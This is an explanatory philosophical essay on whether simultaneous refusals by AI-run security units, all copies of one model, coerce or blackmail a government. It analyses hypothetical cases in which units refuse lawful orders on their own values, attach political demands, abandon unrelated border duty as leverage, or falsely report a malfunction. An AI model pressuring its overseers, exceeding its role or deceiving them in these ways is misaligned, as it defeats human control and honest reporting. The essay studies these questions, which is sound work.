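# When AI-run forces all refuse the same order, is that coercion or blackmail of the government?

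## What kind of refusal is in question?

An AI-run force is an armed or security force in which AI systems operate most of the units. If one AI model ran all the units, they might all refuse at once when an order conflicted with the values the model acquired in training. The units would not have consulted one another, and they might not have asked for anything, but the government would still be unable to carry out its decision. It is hard to say whether such a refusal coerces or even blackmails the government, because philosophers and lawyers developed both ideas for people who choose their actions one at a time.

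No known force runs wholly on one model, but single operators already run hundreds of AI-coordinated drones, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that one leader could in theory control an army of 10 million drones that carry out any command automatically, according to Business Today (2026). The case in question has the same concentration of machines, but they refuse one of the commands. Developers already train some refusals into their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document that shapes the training of the company's model Claude, compares the refusals Anthropic wants to those of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was in open dispute with the US Defense Department over limits on Claude's military use.

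### Why copies tend to refuse together

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training. An operator can load the same parameters onto many machines, and each running instance is a copy. Copies differ in the inputs they receive (camera images, orders, earlier messages) and in chance, since a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. But because they have the same dispositions, two copies that receive the same order in similar circumstances can reach the same answer without coordinating. Refusals that coincide for this reason are correlated refusals.

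Suppose an observer estimates a 30% chance that any given unit will refuse a certain order. If 1,000 human soldiers each decided independently, about 300 would refuse, almost always between 250 and 350, and the commander could work with the rest. If 1,000 copies of an AI all decided alike, the average would still be 300, but there would be a 30% chance that every unit refused, leaving the commander with no one to carry out the order, and a 70% chance that none did. Real soldiers watch one another and share officers, so their decisions are also correlated, and real copies don't match perfectly, so the difference is one of degree, though it is large.

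Researchers can measure how closely copies of a model agree. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability, starting from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the copy had started with. So copies can reach different answers by thinking differently about the same facts. Even so, answers that followed one line of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, which suggests that copies of a model tend to hold similar beliefs. The cases concerned kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments, none of which closely resembles a military order.

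Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave each of four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while varying the random element. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same kind of answer (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) all 20 times. These changes were concentrated among requests whose harm was debatable. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the requests about self-harm were.

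These percentages come from chat requests to models much smaller than the leading ones, so they will not transfer to an army. If the pattern does transfer, AI-run units would refuse a flagrantly wrong order almost unanimously and might split over a debatable one. But if each unit still had a 5% chance of complying with the flagrantly wrong order, about 50 out of 1,000 would obey, and 50 armed units can do a great deal of harm.

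### Values or a fault

A values-based refusal is one in which a unit declines an order because the order conflicts with its trained values, not because it is unable to act or has malfunctioned. Changing the order while leaving the machinery alone shows which kind of refusal it is. Suppose the units will not move a crowd out of a square for the police, but will move the same crowd out of the same square when a flood is coming. They have the ability, and a fault such as a broken radio link would have stopped both operations, so their objection to the police order explains the refusal.

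The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* gives a battlefield version, in which a drone out of contact with its operator detects women and children near the vehicle it has orders to destroy and must call off its own mission. The drone is able to fire but holds back because they are there.

A values-based refusal can also be mistaken. A unit might mistake an armed gang for peaceful protesters and refuse to act against it. Better facts would end the refusal, but it still comes from the unit's values. "Values" here means only dispositions, produced by training, that let an observer predict which orders a unit will decline. This definition applies whether or not the unit feels anything. Smolin and Wilder treat belief in much the same way, as a description that is justified if it predicts behavior.

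### One force, two orders, five refusals

Suppose an elected government has a security force of 1,000 units, all run by one AI model. The force guards the border and polices the capital. Protesters have set up a camp in the capital's main square, and the government orders the force to clear it.

The order comes in two versions. In the first, the government orders the units to fire on peaceful protesters. That order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality is obvious without legal expertise. In the second, the government orders the units to remove the protesters under a decree against the camp, which the courts have upheld. That order is lawful, but many citizens think the decree is wrong, and the model's trained values align with their view.

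Human soldiers' grounds for refusing the two orders would depend on their country. In the United States, a soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, which covers the order to shoot but not the eviction order. German practice also requires orders to be compatible with human dignity, so a German soldier might have an argument for refusing the eviction order. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) calls for a legally protected right to refuse orders that break constitutional or international limits on the use of force. That right would protect a refusal to shoot but would be much harder to invoke against a court-approved eviction. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider refusal by machines and raise the possibility that it could extend beyond orders that appear manifestly unlawful to those that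 merely appear immoral.

The units could refuse in five ways. The table uses the second order. The first order involves no decree, so the thing to withdraw would be the order to fire.

| Form of refusal | What the units do | What they tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | They do not act on the order | Nothing |
| Announced | They do not act on the order | They will not act, and why |
| With a demand | They do not act on the order | They will act again if the government withdraws the decree |
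| Linked | They do not act on the order, and they stop guarding the border | They will return to the border when the government withdraws the decree |
| Concealed | They do not act on the order | They are unable to act, which is false |

A silent refusal and a concealed one may look the same to the ministry for the first hour, because in both cases 1,000 units are standing still. But a concealed refusal leads the government to call in its technicians when the real problem is a moral objection. Anthropic rules out concealed refusal for Claude, which is to be open about declining and not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

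In an announced refusal, the units tell the government why they will not clear the camp, and they do not offer to clear it in return for a concession. If they add a demand, they make their cooperation conditional on the government meeting it. In a linked refusal, the units stop guarding the border. They have no objection to that work and stop only because the government needs it done.

### The words for pressure

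Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Units that stand still use no force, so they could coerce the government only through a threat.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply with a demand, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they comply. Philosophers call the point of comparison for "worse off" the baseline, and they disagree about where to set it. A demand is a condition, stated or clearly implied, that the other party must meet. On most readings, "Withdraw the decree, or the border stays open" contains both a demand and a threat. "We will not shoot these people" contains no stated demand, though a minister may infer one.

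Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions because one can give or withhold something the other party needs. It does not require a threat. The only force guarding the border has leverage over the government even when no order is in dispute and every unit is at its post.

Blackmail is demanding something by threatening to do what one would otherwise be free to do. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime and asking someone to join a trial are each legitimate, but combining them in this way puts undue pressure on the person. The term could therefore apply to the units only if they were free to refuse the eviction and attached a demand to their refusal. If they had no right to refuse, the complaint against them would be a different one.

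Two common assumptions about coercion make this case hard to classify. According to Kiener, most theorists treat "coerce" as a success verb, meaning that a target is coerced only if it gives in, and does so to avoid the threatened harm. On that view, a government that kept its decree and sent human police to the square would not have been coerced by the refusal. Others count the attempt as coercion whatever its result. Almost all theorists also assume that a person or a group does the coercing, so a drought that leaves a government with no choice does not coerce it. A thousand copies of a trained model resemble a group in some respects and a drought in others, and theorists did not have to classify anything like that when they wrote the standard definitions.

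### Why people disagree

The argument for building in such refusals starts from soldiers' ability to question or refuse an unlawful order. Amodei warns, as Business Today reports it, that AI-controlled weapons could take that human judgment off the battlefield. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that as AI replaces people across the whole government, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down an anti-democratic order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a powerful head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's own commands first, whatever the law nominally says, and then use it to seize full control. On this view, a model that refuses to fire on the square replaces a protection that automation would otherwise remove.

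The opposing argument starts from the second order. Voters elected this government and judges reviewed its decree. If 100 human officers had objected to the eviction, the government could have sent 100 others. When every machine runs the same model, there are no others to send, so a disposition trained in by the developer would decide a question that the constitution gives to elected officials. A flaw in that disposition would also appear in every machine at once; Anthropic notes that a model operating at scale can duplicate its errors. Governments present human control as the core of responsible military AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a power to refuse orders conflicts with that principle. Yet Amnesty International, according to the same article, objects to autonomous weapons partly because a machine cannot refuse an unlawful command, so a critic of these weapons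 can want both human control and machines that refuse.

An obvious compromise is to tie refusal to the law. Forethought recommends that developers adopt rules under which AI systems follow the law and do not assist with coups. In the square, such a rule seems to give the right result for both orders, since the units would refuse to shoot but would carry out the eviction. However, this works only while the courts are independent. A government that has packed its courts can get a decree upheld too, and the units would then have to judge whether they should obey the ruling, which is the kind of judgment the rule was meant to avoid.

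## Is a government made worse off than it is entitled to be?

Anyone who accuses the units of threatening the government has to specify the baseline against which their refusal makes it worse off. The government is always worse off than it would be if the units obeyed, but it may have lost nothing it had a right to, since no government has a right to have peaceful protesters shot. Philosophers have argued about which baseline to use since 1969, and whether refusing a given order counts as a threat depends on that choice.

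### Nozick's seven conditions

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay called "Coercion". The course handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) reconstructs how Nozick took an older definition, by Hart and Honoré, and repaired it against counterexamples. In the repaired version, one party coerces another into not doing something if and only if:

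1. The first party knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if the second does the act.
2. That consequence makes the act substantially less attractive to the second party.
3. Part of the first party's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes the act worse for the second.
4. The second party does not do the act.
5. Part of its reason for holding back is to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely.
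6. It knows that the first party has threatened it.
7. It would be worse off doing the act and suffering the consequence than giving way.

The sixth condition excludes a case in which someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning to shoot, but the hearer takes it as a friendly warning about a loose rock overhead and stops for that reason. The seventh excludes a case in which a listener says "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off". The speaker wants to be heard and so falls silent, but talking to a switched-off hearing aid would have been no worse than saying nothing, and Nozick does not count this as coercion.

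An announced refusal closely resembles the hearing-aid case. The units tell the ministry that if it orders them to clear the square, they will stay where they are. If the ministry gives the order anyway, it still has a camp in the square, as it would have without the order, and is otherwise no worse off except for some embarrassment. The same goes for the order to fire. The third condition, which Nozick uses to tell threats from warnings, fails too, because the units refuse on account of what they would have to do, not to make giving the order less attractive. On Nozick's account, then, a bare refusal of either order is not coercion, whether or not the order is lawful.

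In the linked refusal, by contrast, the units leave the border until the government withdraws the decree, so a government that keeps the decree also has an open border. If the units left to make the government withdraw the decree, and it does so because the border is open, they have met every condition on the list, provided that what they said was a threat.

That proviso matters more in a milder case. Suppose the units say they will clear the square only after the government opens an inquiry into the protesters' complaints. If the government refuses, it loses the eviction. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on whether the government could already count on the eviction.

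### Threat or offer?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a method for telling threats from offers. Either kind of proposal contains two conditional statements, here "if there is no inquiry, the camp stays" and "if there is an inquiry, we will clear it". The method takes the statement whose outcome the recipient likes less and compares that outcome with the baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her valuables gets hurt, which does not normally happen to people who keep their valuables, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who does not pay for a holiday gets no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman is making an offer.

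Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of these words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

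The table applies these measures to the two orders. It covers only whether the refusal leaves the government worse off, not whether the forces make a demand, which a threat also requires.

| What the refusal is compared with | Refusing to fire | Refusing to evict |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience, because the ministry expected it | Worse off | Worse off |
| Refusal, because earlier tests had shown the model would refuse | No worse off | No worse off |
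| What the units ought to do | No worse off | Worse off, if they ought to obey lawful orders |
| Expected obedience or required conduct, whichever the government prefers | Worse off | Worse off |

The second row is a problem for anyone who bases the case on expectations. On that basis, a ministry that had read the test reports would lose nothing when the units refused, while one that had not read them would lose a great deal, even though the units behaved identically. And if a model had refused evictions for years, agreeing to carry one out in exchange for an inquiry would count as a generous offer to the government.

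The last row is stranger because Nozick's tie-break, which works well for the slave, here lets the party giving the order choose the baseline. A government that orders a massacre prefers obedience, so obedience becomes the baseline and units that refuse make the government worse off. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another case in which Nozick accepted a similar result. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers the usual sale, so the new terms are a threat, even though the supplier morally ought to sell nothing.

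The philosopher Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences count in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utility does not seem to coerce customers when it cuts off those who refuse to pay, even though they would prefer free electricity. A government's preference for obedience is likewise a poor measure of what it has lost when its forces refuse an order.

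### Price, need and alternatives

Harry Frankfurt used a simpler example to object to the "normal course of events" as a baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were used to being, but has only made them a poorer offer. According to the handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), Frankfurt instead compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. On that comparison, withholding a benefit is not usually a threat. It becomes one when the proposer has the other party in their power, meaning that the other party cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and can get it from the proposer only on unfair or improper terms.

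Whether the government can get the service elsewhere depends on what it has bought. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a robber's victim owns magic boots and can escape instantly, so the robber has no power over him. A government with enough human police in reserve is much like that victim, but a government that runs every unit on one model is not. How urgently the government needs the service depends on the task. Many governments could tolerate a camp in a square for some weeks, while an unguarded border might be an emergency within hours.

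The two orders differ in what the units demand from the government. If they ask only that it withdraw the order to shoot, they are asking for something it must do anyway, which can hardly be improper. But whether to hold an inquiry is a political decision, and refusing to carry out a lawful eviction until the government agrees to one looks improper even if the inquiry would do good.

Zimmerman argues that a threat can be coercive even when the demand is proper. Suppose a donor who has given money to a college for years, without any obligation to do so, threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman counts this threat as coercive, even though the demand may be just and the donor owes the college nothing. By the same reasoning, units that abandoned the border until the government withdrew the order to shoot would be coercing it in a good cause, which seems a fair description. That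 description would not fit units that declined to shoot but kept guarding the border.

Later work usually starts from Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, which sets out a two-part test. The first part is whether the proposer would make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating the recipient's rights. The second is whether the recipient has any reasonable choice except to give in.

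A refusal to fire fails the first part of the test, whatever the units ask for in return, because nobody owes it to a government to shoot its citizens. The proposal to trade the eviction for an inquiry passes the first part only if someone owed the government the eviction. It would also have to pass the second part, and the government might have several alternatives, such as sending human police, negotiating with the protesters, waiting, or having the supplier change the model. Waiting a week is reasonable if the camp is a nuisance, but may not be if the camp blocks the only road to a hospital.

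Wertheimer used different baselines for different purposes. The handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) lists three: what would predictably happen, what morality requires, and how the proposal feels to the person receiving it. Someone who proposes to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000 makes an offer by the first baseline and, if they have a duty to help, a threat by the second. A minister with a thousand idle machines outside may well feel threatened, and that feeling is relevant under the third. But whether anyone has wronged the government is a question about rights. For questions of wrongdoing, Wertheimer's analysis seems to require the moral baseline, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

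### Coercion as the power to enforce

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that the search for a baseline is misguided because it focuses on how the target's gains and losses change and neglects what enables the coercer to change them. For Anderson, one party coerces another when it creates or exploits a large power imbalance in order to restrict a broad range of the other's actions. Locking someone up is a central example, although Nozick's conditions exclude it. On this account, threats work because they draw on the same kind of power, and an act can be coercive even if the target defies it.

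This theory needs no prior judgment about who is in the right. In an earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson compares a robber who threatens a victim with a policeman who threatens the robber. Both use the same technique, but the policeman is justified in doing so. Anderson adds that states may stop private groups from imposing even noble aims on others by force, and that explaining why requires a concept of coercion that covers good causes as well as bad ones.

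In the case of the square, the theory implies that idle units are not coercing the government, because they are not using their enormous physical power on anyone. If they formed a line to keep human police out of the square, they would be coercing it, whether the police had come to evict the protesters or to shoot them. Most people would call the coercion justified if the police had come to shoot.

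Anderson also counts some refusals as coercion. A monopolist who threatens to withhold food, water or housing can disable someone as thoroughly as a jailer can, and a government depends on armed force much as a person depends on those goods. Units that refuse one operation leave the government able to do nearly everything else, but they would come much closer to disabling it if they abandoned the border or stopped work altogether.

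Two features of Anderson's account weaken the government's complaint. Anderson is less concerned with power that someone gains through another's imprudence, and distinguishes finding a person in a hole from digging the hole and pushing them in. A government that chose to run every unit on one model is partly responsible for its own vulnerability. Anderson also holds that officials do not themselves coerce anyone while they keep to their institutional role, although the state may coerce through them. This exemption does not cover officials who use their power at their own discretion. A unit that refuses a manifestly unlawful order is doing what a soldier's role requires, but one that refuses to carry out a lawful eviction because it disfavours the decree has left that role. Anderson concedes that deciding whether an official has used power arbitrarily may take a normative judgment. So although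 the theory is designed to do without entitlements, applying it here requires deciding which orders soldiers must obey.

### Which orders soldiers must obey

In the United States, the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers disobey such an order at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

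In those cases soldiers have a duty to refuse, and they can be punished for obeying. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, denies defendants before the court a defence of superior orders if the order was manifestly unlawful. An American court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he had acted under orders.

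Human soldiers who refuse to fire on the protesters therefore don't deprive the government of anything it was owed. If they refuse to carry out the lawful eviction, the government generally gets less than it was entitled to.

Orders that are unlawful but not obviously so fall between the two. Suppose the units refuse the eviction, and a month later a higher court strikes down the decree. In one sense the government lost nothing, because it never had the authority to clear the square. But soldiers who refused on the day would have been guessing how the appeal would turn out. The law gives the government the benefit of the doubt because an army could not function if its members litigated every order first. A government can therefore have a claim to obedience until a court rules, even if it turns out to have had no right to what it ordered.

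### Does a machine owe what a soldier owes?

American recruits swear to obey the orders of the president and of the officers appointed over them. Conscripts may never have agreed to serve, but the law still binds them. AI-run units have taken no oath, and the American military code does not list machines among those it binds. If the units owe no obedience, it is hard to see how their refusal could deprive the government of anything they owed it.

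The same difficulty arises for any refusal to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that throwing someone overboard violates their rights, but it is less clear that refusing an easy rescue does if one never agreed to perform it. Withholding something makes people worse off than they ought to be only if someone already had a duty to provide it.

A job can create such a duty. In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, Garnett (2018) describes two pharmacists who each ask $50 for an urgently needed medicine. One runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other holds a publicly funded post and must dispense the medicine free, but wants the $50 as a kickback. Only the second seems to coerce the patient. The units resemble the public pharmacist in that they fill soldiers' posts at public expense and the country relies on them. But the pharmacist accepted the post and can be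 dismissed or prosecuted for abusing it. An operator can switch a unit off or retrain it, but neither step enforces a promise.

Placing the duty on the supplier and the operators is more workable than placing it on the machine. The supplier owes what its contract promises. If it promised a model that would carry out every lawful order, refusing the eviction order breaches the contract, and the government is worse off than it was entitled to be and has a claim against the company. If the supplier disclosed that the model would refuse contested evictions and the government bought it anyway, the government has no contractual claim to that service. Operators have the usual legal duty to follow orders. An officer who passes on the eviction order has met that duty even if the units then refuse, but an officer who deliberately configured them to frustrate lawful orders has breached it.

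After a fully disclosed sale, perhaps nobody owed the government the eviction. The government would still have the authority to clear the square, just as a landlord with a court order may evict a tenant even though no particular locksmith has to change the lock. But soldiers normally do owe the government obedience. By replacing them with machines that do not, it gave up part of what it had been entitled to. Voters who wanted the decree enforced could reasonably blame the ministry for buying the machines.

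### Does a moral baseline assume its answer?

The moral baseline gives the most plausible verdicts on the two orders, but Zimmerman argues that such a baseline makes the idea of coercion useless. He considers whether capitalists coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. If we must first show that capitalism is unjust before we can call its wage offers coercive, we have already settled the main dispute, and Zimmerman asks "who would care?" whether the offers are also coercive. People object to coercion because it undermines freedom, and a definition based on prior rights leaves that reason out. Kiener lists the related charges that moralized theories make the concept redundant, are circular, and explain things in the wrong order.

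In the eviction case, the circular argument would be that the refusal is coercive because the government had a right to obedience, and wrong because it is coercive. This would give someone who doubted that right no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

Part of the reply is that theories without a moral baseline also have problems. Garnett notes that the two pharmacists do much the same thing and leave their customers with much the same choice, so the difference seems to be the patient's prior right to the medicine. *Are Markets Coercive?* argues that if withholding something another person badly needs were enough for coercion, anyone who declined to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needed it, which is absurd. But the paper also rejects the view that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition.

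The circularity can also be avoided, because courts decide whether an order is lawful without first deciding whether refusing it would be coercive. The government's entitlement to obedience therefore has a source outside the theory of coercion. But soldiers can leave a government worse off than it is entitled to be without coercing it, as when they refuse to carry out a lawful eviction and ask for nothing. Coercion by threat also requires a demand and, on Wertheimer's test, that the government have no reasonable alternative to meeting it.

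If two people disagree about the eviction because they disagree about whether anyone owed the government obedience, Zimmerman is still right that neither can win the argument by using the word "coercion". An official who says that the machines coerced the government must first show that someone owed it to the government to carry out the eviction.

Garnett suggests that the two camps have been describing different things. In one example, A threatens to leave B, who loves A deeply, unless B cuts ties with a religious community. A has every right to leave, so A does not violate B's rights, but B still ends up living under A's will. Garnett keeps the moral baseline for identifying wrongs and uses a second concept of coercion for this kind of subjection, which is bad for people even when nobody has wronged them. Garnett designed the second concept for human lives, so a government could suffer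 such a loss only on behalf of the citizens it acts for. If voters chose the decree and no one will enforce it, they have lost some control over their own affairs, but it is much harder to name anything of value that they lose when the units refuse to fire on the square.

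## What separates a refusal from a threat to refuse?

A threat needs a demand, but it can be hard to tell whether units that refuse an order have made one, because anyone can phrase a refusal as a condition. "If you order us to fire, we will stay where we are" has the same form as "If you keep the decree, we will leave the border", so the wording alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a threat.

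Every refusal depends on what the government orders, but some also depend on what it gives in return. A refusal is conditional if the refusers offer to lift it in exchange for something. It is unconditional if they would not lift it in exchange for anything, and would keep it up even if it could not change the government's policy. Units that will not fire on peaceful protesters, but would fire on gunmen attacking the camp, are still refusing unconditionally, because the gunmen are a different target, not something the government gave the units to end their refusal.

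Some conditions are harder to classify. Suppose the units will clear the camp only if the protesters get an hour to pack and an ambulance stands by. These terms change what happens to the people in the square, so the units are agreeing to a milder operation than the one the ministry ordered. If the units instead demand an inquiry into the protesters' complaints, the eviction itself would be the same, so they seem to be trading their obedience for a concession. A defender of the units could answer that an eviction is fair only after someone has heard the protesters. To check, the ministry could offer something else the protesters want, such as the release of a jailed leader. If the units would accept that in place of the inquiry, they are trading, but if they would accept only the inquiry, their condition is more like the demand for an ambulance.

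### Threats and warnings

Nozick separated threats from warnings by looking at why the speaker would carry out the consequence. In one example, an employer tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. The handout *Coercion: Nozick* sets out four versions. The statement is a threat if the employer would rather stay in business but commits to closing to deter the workers. It is also a threat if the employer is indifferent and makes the announcement to influence the vote. It is a warning if the employer would prefer closing to dealing with a union and says so only to inform the workers. In the disputed version, the employer truthfully says that it would close, but hopes that the news will change the vote.

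Units that announce a refusal will often hope to change the government's plans. Suppose they tell the ministry on Monday that they will not clear the camp on Tuesday, partly so that the minister will drop the plan. On Nozick's view this is still a warning, as long as they would refuse on Tuesday for reasons of their own. The handout's example is a teacher who tells a lazy student to expect a failing grade, hoping that the student will work harder. The teacher does not fail students to make laziness less attractive, so the hope explains the announcement but not the grade. Critics may reply that the line between a warning and a threat is unstable if people speak in order to change someone's behaviour.

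The critics' view is awkward because, if hoping to change the minister's mind turned an announcement into a threat, units that wanted to avoid threatening anyone would have to keep quiet until the order came. The minister would then learn of the refusal only once police vans were parked around the square, whereas a government told on Monday could still call in human officers or talk to the protesters. Nozick's view seems better, but it makes the answer depend on the units' reasons for refusing, which the ministry cannot observe directly.

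### The employer in court

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a real version of the employer's case in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969). During a union's organising drive, a company called Sinclair told its workers in speeches, pamphlets and letters that its finances were precarious and that the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike to get what it wanted. It said a strike would probably shut the plant and leave the workers struggling to find other jobs. Sinclair argued that American labour law protected these statements, because it lets employers express opinions about unions as long as they don't threaten reprisals or promise benefits.

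Under the Court's ruling, an employer may predict that a plant will close for reasons outside its control if objective facts support the prediction. It may also say that it has already decided to close the plant if the union wins. It may not imply that it might or might not act on its own initiative for reasons unrelated to economic necessity. Sinclair had no basis for assuming that the union would need to strike, because the union had not yet made any demands. The company also admitted that it had no grounds for blaming unions for other closings in the area. An employer's honest belief that the plant will close is no defence, because the prediction must rest on objective facts.

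In *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co* (1969), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished two kinds of improper statement by employers: threats to deliberately inflict unnecessary harm, and predictions, unsupported by evidence, that harm outside the employer's control is likely. The court did not consider the second kind retaliatory.

*Gissel* interprets a labour statute and does not govern armies, but the distinction also applies here. Units that say they will not clear the camp are reporting something like a decision already made. Test records showing that the model refused in 990 of 1,000 trial evictions would be strong evidence for their forecast. If the units added that "other things may stop working too", they would be implying that they could choose whether to take further action, which the Court treated as a threat. They would also fail the Court's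 test if they predicted riots across the country without evidence, even if they intended to do nothing themselves.

The Court also looked at what the speaker intended and what the listener understood. Workers depend on their employer for a living, so they pick up hints that a listener with less at stake would ignore. In an army that runs on one model, the minister instead depends on the units, because nobody else can carry out the orders, and so may hear a threat in a plain statement of fact. Units that want to avoid misunderstanding should say which duties they will keep performing.

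Nozick's approach and the Court's can give different answers. An employer who commits the firm to closing purely to frighten the workers makes a threat by Nozick's standard, but could truthfully report the closing as a decision already made. The Court would probably still have objected, because it was suspicious of reasons unrelated to economic necessity. The same difficulty arises with a trained model, because training settles many of its decisions long before anyone gives the order.

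### Refusing and protesting

A minister may suspect that the units are campaigning against the decree. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent, conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy, and it appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Conscientious refusal is noncompliance with a more or less direct order. Rawls gives the example of a soldier who disobeys an order that seems manifestly contrary to the moral law of war. People who refuse in this way are not necessarily making an appeal to anyone. They hope the need to disobey will never arise, and they may not expect to change any policy.

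A refusal to fire on protesters fits this description closely. Rawls adds that people who plan civil disobedience should usually try legal means first, but a soldier given an inherently evil command need not obey it while waiting for an appeal to higher authority. A refusal to evict can take the same form, but Rawls does not think conscience always excuses disobedience. For example, the law may forbid human sacrifice even when the believers are sincere.

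Units that explain their reasons to the ministry are still only refusing. If they broadcast those reasons to voters just before an election, they would come much closer to civil disobedience. Rawls concedes that real cases have no sharp boundary between refusal and civil disobedience, and that one act can have strong elements of both. But he holds that even civil disobedience may warn and admonish without being a threat. The units' wish to change the decree therefore does not by itself make their refusal a threat.

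Rawls appears to offer a defence of the linked refusal, in which the units abandon the border until the government withdraws the decree. He allows people who commit civil disobedience to break a law other than the one they oppose. Someone protesting a harsh treason law, for example, might trespass rather than commit treason. The units likewise refuse a duty they accept in order to protest the decree. But trespassers present a case that the majority can hear and reject, whereas an open border harms the country until the government gives in, whether or not the units' argument persuades anyone. The linked refusal is therefore closer to what Rawls calls militant action, which uses disruption to force a change.

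### Three tests

These distinctions suggest three tests that an investigator could apply to a mass refusal.

One test is whether the copies would refuse even if nothing could change the government's mind. The investigator could run the model through a simulated eviction in which the decision is final and human police will clear the camp whatever the units do. Suppose the copies refuse in 95% of runs when they might change the decision. If they still refuse in 94% of runs when they cannot, few of the refusals depended on the chance of changing it. If the figure falls to 40%, more than half of them did. Copies can hope to change the policy and still pass, as long as they would refuse without that hope. The result could be misleading if the copies recognised the simulation as a test, since they might then behave differently.

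Another test is whether the copies withhold only the act they object to. Firing on the crowd is plainly part of that act, and so is choosing targets for another shooter. Driving ammunition to the square is less direct, but if the copies would drive the same lorry there carrying blankets, their objection is to the shooting. Guarding the border contributes nothing to the eviction, so copies that stop guarding it are doing so to put pressure on the government.

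Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a similar move in trade talks. While two countries negotiate tariffs on cheese and cars, one threatens to change some other tariff purely as punishment. The threat works only if that country can bring the other tariff into the talks, so the other country can protect itself by giving its negotiators authority to discuss only cheese and cars. A government could likewise insist on treating the border and the square as separate matters, but it would need someone to guard the border in the meantime.

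The remaining test is whether the copies offer to lift the refusal in exchange for a concession. They can make such an offer without naming the concession, for instance by hinting repeatedly that the ministry knows what would help. But answering a question is not in itself an offer. If the minister asks when they would clear the square, and they reply that they would do so in a flood, they are describing the limits of their objection.

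The tests only separate refusals from threats. They do not settle whether either is justified.

### The five forms of refusal

The table applies the tests to the eviction order and assumes that the units' objection to the eviction is genuine.

| Form of refusal | Would they refuse even if nothing could change the government's mind? | Do they withhold only the act they object to? | Do they offer to lift the refusal for a concession? | Result |
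|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Announced | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal with a warning |
| With a demand | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Conditional refusal; a threat if someone owed the government the eviction |
| Linked | Yes for the eviction, no for the border | No | Yes | Threat |
| Concealed | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal with a lie |

How much a demand adds to a refusal depends on what the units ask for. Asking the ministry to cancel the eviction order adds almost nothing, because a cancelled order leaves nothing to refuse. If they ask it to withdraw the decree or open an inquiry, they want something the refusal alone would not get them. The units might be bluffing, so it is uncertain whether they would keep refusing if the ministry rejected their demand. Some would clear the camp after a final rejection, while others would still refuse.

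The linked refusal is the clearest threat in the table. For Schelling, some threats only tell the other side what the speaker would have reason to do anyway, such as fight back against an attack. The distinctive kind is a threat that the speaker has no incentive to carry out, before or after the event. The linked refusal is of this kind because the units don't object to border duty itself. Once the government has refused to give in, they gain nothing by staying away, except perhaps a reputation that makes their next threat more believable.

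Like a silent refusal, a concealed refusal is not a threat by these tests. Nozick required the target to know about the threat, and Schelling points out that the threatener has to communicate it. If the forces blame their inaction on failed radios, a minister who believes them sees no demand to comply with and has no reason to think a concession would help.

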